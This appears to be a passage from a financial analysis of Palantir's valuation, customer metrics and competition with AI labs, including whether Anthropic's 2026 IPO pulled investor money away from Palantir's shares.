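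Palantir's net dollar retention of 165% is the best evidence that its customers are happy. It means that a group of customers that spent $100 million a year ago now spends $165 million, after accounting for those that left or cut back. The figure was 134% a year earlier, so existing customers have been increasing their spending faster since the labs began to compete for this work.

Some customers may have left even though the average is high. If customers responsible for 10% of the old spending had left, the others would have needed to spend 83% more to bring the group's total to 165% of its old level, and some of them increased their spending by far more than that. Departures can also take time to show up in the measure, because a customer that has decided to leave may keep paying until its contract ends.

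Palantir's 20 largest customers spent an average of $146 million each over the 12 months to September, 76% more than in the previous 12 months. Together they provided about 40% of revenue. Losing an average one of these customers would cost Palantir about 2% of its revenue, which it could replace within weeks at its current growth rate. Losing five to a lab would be much more serious, mainly because investors would start to doubt whether Palantir could keep the other 15.

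Palantir grew more slowly outside the United States. Commercial revenue there rose 21% from a year earlier but only 1% from the previous quarter, to $184 million. Government revenue there rose 31%, to $192 million. Together, the two made up 16% of Palantir's total revenue.

The labs probably don't explain this weakness. They sell heavily in the United States, where Palantir's revenue more than doubled. If they were taking many of its customers, the damage should have appeared there too. Slower adoption of AI in Europe and worries there about American suppliers are more likely causes. Karp has long complained about Europe, and in August he said that Palantir supported many institutions there although "the growth sucks".

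### What does the share price assume?

Gerut put Palantir's market value at $430 billion on the day of the third-quarter results. Compared with the revenue it expects for 2026, that gives:

$430 billion ÷ $8.53 billion ≈ 50

Investors were paying about $50 for each dollar of this year's sales. Palantir expects adjusted free cash flow, roughly the cash left after running and investing in the business, of $4.8 billion to $5 billion in 2026. At that rate, Palantir would take almost 90 years to earn back its market value, so the price makes sense only if the company becomes many times larger.

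A simple model shows how sensitive such a price is to expectations. Suppose that revenue grows at a steady rate for five years, that investors will then pay 15 times sales, and that they want a return of 10% a year in the meantime. The value today is:

Value = current revenue × (1 + growth rate)^5 × 15 ÷ 1.10^5

The model leaves out the cash Palantir earns in the meantime and any new shares it issues. With growth of 40% a year, the model gives a value close to the actual one.

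| Expected growth per year | Revenue after five years | Value today | Change in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $45.9 billion | $427 billion | – |
| 35% | $38.2 billion | $356 billion | −17% |
| 30% | $31.7 billion | $295 billion | −31% |

If investors lowered their forecast for Palantir's annual revenue growth from 40% to 35%, the company would lose about $71 billion of its value. Its first-year revenue would be only about $430 million below the earlier forecast, and revenue would still more than quadruple over the five years. Investors might also decide that a slower-growing company deserves a lower multiple at the end of that period. With 35% growth and a final multiple of 12 instead of 15, the value falls to $285 billion, a third less than under the original assumptions.

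The labs could hurt Palantir's shareholders without taking any of its customers. The share price could fall simply because investors believe that better coding agents will force Palantir to lower its prices in 2029. A falling share price therefore can't show that the labs have already damaged Palantir's business.

Palantir's shares fell despite strong results in late 2025, before Frontier or the labs' services businesses existed. Mohanty and Panda report that the shares lost nearly 19% in about a month, although Palantir had just reported revenue growth of 62.8%. They link the fall to caution about highly valued AI companies in general. After the latest results, the shares rose about 1.5% in after-hours trading and then fell 3.6%, even though revenue, profit and the forecast had all beaten expectations. For a company worth $430 billion, that is a loss of about $15 billion, or almost seven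 times the quarter's revenue.

### The case for betting against Palantir

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. They can profit even if Palantir keeps growing, as long as it grows more slowly than investors have priced in.

Several of Palantir's third-quarter figures support the skeptics' case. Contract value grew far more slowly than revenue, and remaining deal value rose only 2% from the previous quarter, after rising 11% in the second. Customer growth also slowed. A few very large customers supply much of the revenue, and five-sixths of it comes from one country. Because the shares trade at 50 times sales, they could fall even if none of these weaknesses becomes a crisis.

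The labs strengthen this case by making Palantir's distant future less certain. More than half of the company's value in the model depends on its business after the first five years, because the final multiple of 15 reflects expected later growth. By then a lab's agents may be able to build and maintain something like the Ontology for each customer. The 2026 results can't rule this out, and such doubts hurt a company priced for decades of success more than one priced at three times sales.

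A short seller who correctly judged Palantir to be overpriced could easily have run out of money before the price fell, because short sellers lose money for as long as the price rises. Palantir's growth rate plus its adjusted operating margin has increased for 13 quarters in a row, reaching 158% in the third quarter. Investors call this measure the Rule of 40 because they generally consider a software company healthy if the sum reaches 40%.

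### The case for paying so much

Supporters answer that rapid growth quickly makes a high price look reasonable. If revenue doubled in 2027 and the share price stayed the same, Palantir would trade at 25 times sales instead of 50. In August Karp said he was pushing the company to grow for the next 18 months at least as fast as its US commercial business, which was then growing 149%. That would be extraordinary for a company of this size, and Palantir doesn't officially forecast anything close to it. But it has repeatedly beaten its forecasts, including by about 7% in the third quarter.

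Karp also suggested in November that the commercial business alone probably justifies Palantir's whole market value. Commercial revenue was $1.168 billion in the quarter, or $4.7 billion a year at that pace, so the market value is 92 times annual commercial sales. Growth of 113% a year might justify that if it lasted several years. Karp's claim depends on the optimistic forecast, so it isn't evidence for it.

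Karp told Luria that Palantir and Anthropic are in "a symbiotic relationship", because Anthropic enlarges the market for AI and Palantir serves the customers who want it to work in their operations. He said Palantir very rarely tries to take a customer from Anthropic. This is milder than his view in August, when he accused the labs of wanting to colonise their customers. The milder view also fits the figures better, since both companies have been growing very quickly.

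Palantir and the labs may still end up competing. "I don't know at what point we become competitive with each other," Karp said. As long as most large companies are still trying out AI, a lab and Palantir can both double their sales by finding new customers. Once most of those companies have chosen a system for running agents, one supplier will more often grow by taking sales from the other.

Sankar says Palantir already wins when it competes with the labs. In August he described a trial at a large Silicon Valley technology company, where a lab's deployment team and Palantir's engineers had the same time and the same models. By his account, the lab produced nothing of value, while Palantir won a contract worth $10 million a year. The trial is the most direct comparison either side has offered, but Palantir did not name the company or the lab, and it has an incentive to tell investors only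 about the contests it wins. The lab also chose a different problem to work on, so the customer was not comparing the two teams on the same task.

### Did investors sell Palantir to buy Anthropic?

The labs can also affect Palantir's share price by selling their own shares. In July, Kahn relayed a friend's theory that investors would sell other technology shares to buy into the labs' offerings. Anthropic's offering on 19 November was the first chance to test this theory.

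Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares at $83 each. The total reached $93.5 billion after the banks used their option to sell more, and a private sale at the same time raised another $26 billion, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic slides nearly 10 pc after blockbuster IPO debut* (2026). Whether sales this large moved Palantir's share price depends on what investors sold to pay for them.

If investors paid for the original $81 billion by selling the same fraction of each company in a pool, that fraction would be $81 billion divided by the pool's value. The pool values here are assumed round numbers.

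| What investors sell | Value of the pool | Fraction of each company sold | Palantir shares sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI and software companies most like Anthropic | $2 trillion | 4.1% | $17 billion |
| US shares in general | $60 trillion | 0.14% | $0.6 billion |

If prices fell by the same fraction, the narrow pool would mean a noticeable loss for Palantir's shareholders, while the broad pool would mean a loss too small to notice. The Nasdaq 100, an index of large companies on the Nasdaq exchange, often moves ten times as much in a day. Using the full $93.5 billion raises both fractions by about 15%.

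Prices don't have to fall by the same fraction that investors sell. Every share sold has a buyer, and the price may hardly move if plenty of buyers think Palantir is worth $430 billion, though it could fall by more than 4% if few do. Some investors also had cash and did not need to sell.

Small investors can't have had much effect on Palantir's share price on the first day of Anthropic's trading. They bought about $772 million of Anthropic shares, a record for a debut in Vanda Research's data, according to The News International's *Anthropic stock drops after IPO as AI trade faces reality check* (2026). If they had raised all of that money by selling Palantir shares, they would have sold less than 0.2% of the company. Most Vanguard clients who choose their own investments did not take part, according to Vanguard data cited in Almazora's *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting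 IPO* (2026). Any large effect must have come from the big funds that Kahn's friend had in mind.

A fund manager who wanted a fast-growing AI company had a reason to prefer Anthropic to Palantir, because the same money bought more sales. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) put Anthropic's valuation at about 40 times its sales over the previous 12 months. Palantir's was about 59 times at the beginning of November. But Palantir's sales were far more profitable, so it was not obviously worse value.

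### How the market's fall hides the answer

The natural test is to compare Palantir's share price with the wider market before and after the offering. If the Nasdaq fell by 6% and Palantir by 10%, only the extra 4 percentage points would need a special explanation.

But the market was falling for other reasons. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had its worst day on record in late October and lost $505 billion in value within days of its results. That loss was six times the size of Anthropic's original offering and came three weeks earlier. Intel lost about 29% in the same week. Gerut describes investors who feared that AI spending was running far ahead of returns.

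*Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026) mentions more bad news from just before the debut: Nvidia's chief executive resigned the week before, and voters elected lawmakers who had campaigned against data centres. Both events could have pushed down AI shares even if Anthropic had stayed private.

The Nasdaq 100 stood at 28,116 on 2 November. By 24 November it had fallen about 6% to 26,388, according to the prices shown with *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026). If Palantir had moved with the index, its value would have dropped from $430 billion to about $404 billion. But highly valued shares often move more than the market. If Palantir normally moved twice as much as the index, its value would have dropped to about $377 billion without anyone selling its shares to buy Anthropic's.

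Those two estimates differ by $26 billion, while even the narrow pool implies only $17 billion of selling. An ordinary disagreement about how strongly Palantir follows the market therefore matters more than the effect being tested. A fall in Palantir's price during those weeks can neither confirm Kahn's theory nor rule it out.

Other companies' share prices are slightly more informative. Anthropic fell along with older technology companies, which looks more like investors leaving AI than selling software companies to buy Anthropic shares. If investors had mainly been moving money into Anthropic, its shares should have held up while the others fell. Anthropic's shares opened above $111, closed their first day at $97.17 and lost another 8.5% the next day. By 24 November they were trading below the offer price. Chipmakers had some of the worst losses in early trading on 20 November, with Advanced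 Micro Devices down about 7%, while Microsoft lost a little over 1%.

The pattern had changed by 4 December. Fortune reported that Anthropic's shares then stood about 45% above the offer price, although technology shares were still under pressure. That is closer to what the theory predicts, but good news about Anthropic would have had the same effect. Large investors could also have sold Palantir well before the debut, since Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and investors had expected an offering since the summer. If so, a comparison that starts in November would miss much of the selling.

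Some selling may still come from index funds. When an index that includes Palantir adds Anthropic, the funds that track it have to buy Anthropic shares and sell a little of everything else they hold, whatever their managers think of either company. Because they would spread the sales over the whole index, the effect on Palantir should be closer to the broad pool than to the narrow one.

Even a large fall in the share price caused by the offering would do little harm to Palantir's business. The company had $10.4 billion in cash and US government bonds at the end of September and generated $1.2 billion in cash in the third quarter, so it doesn't need to sell shares to pay its bills. The main harm would be to hiring. Palantir recorded $319 million in stock-based pay that quarter, and if the share price fell by a third, it would have to issue 50% more shares to give its engineers the same value.

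OpenAI has indicated that it may go public in 2027. Its offering would be a better test if the market were calmer. The test would be especially useful if Palantir's shares fell on the days investors had to pay for their OpenAI shares, but shares in similar software companies didn't fall.
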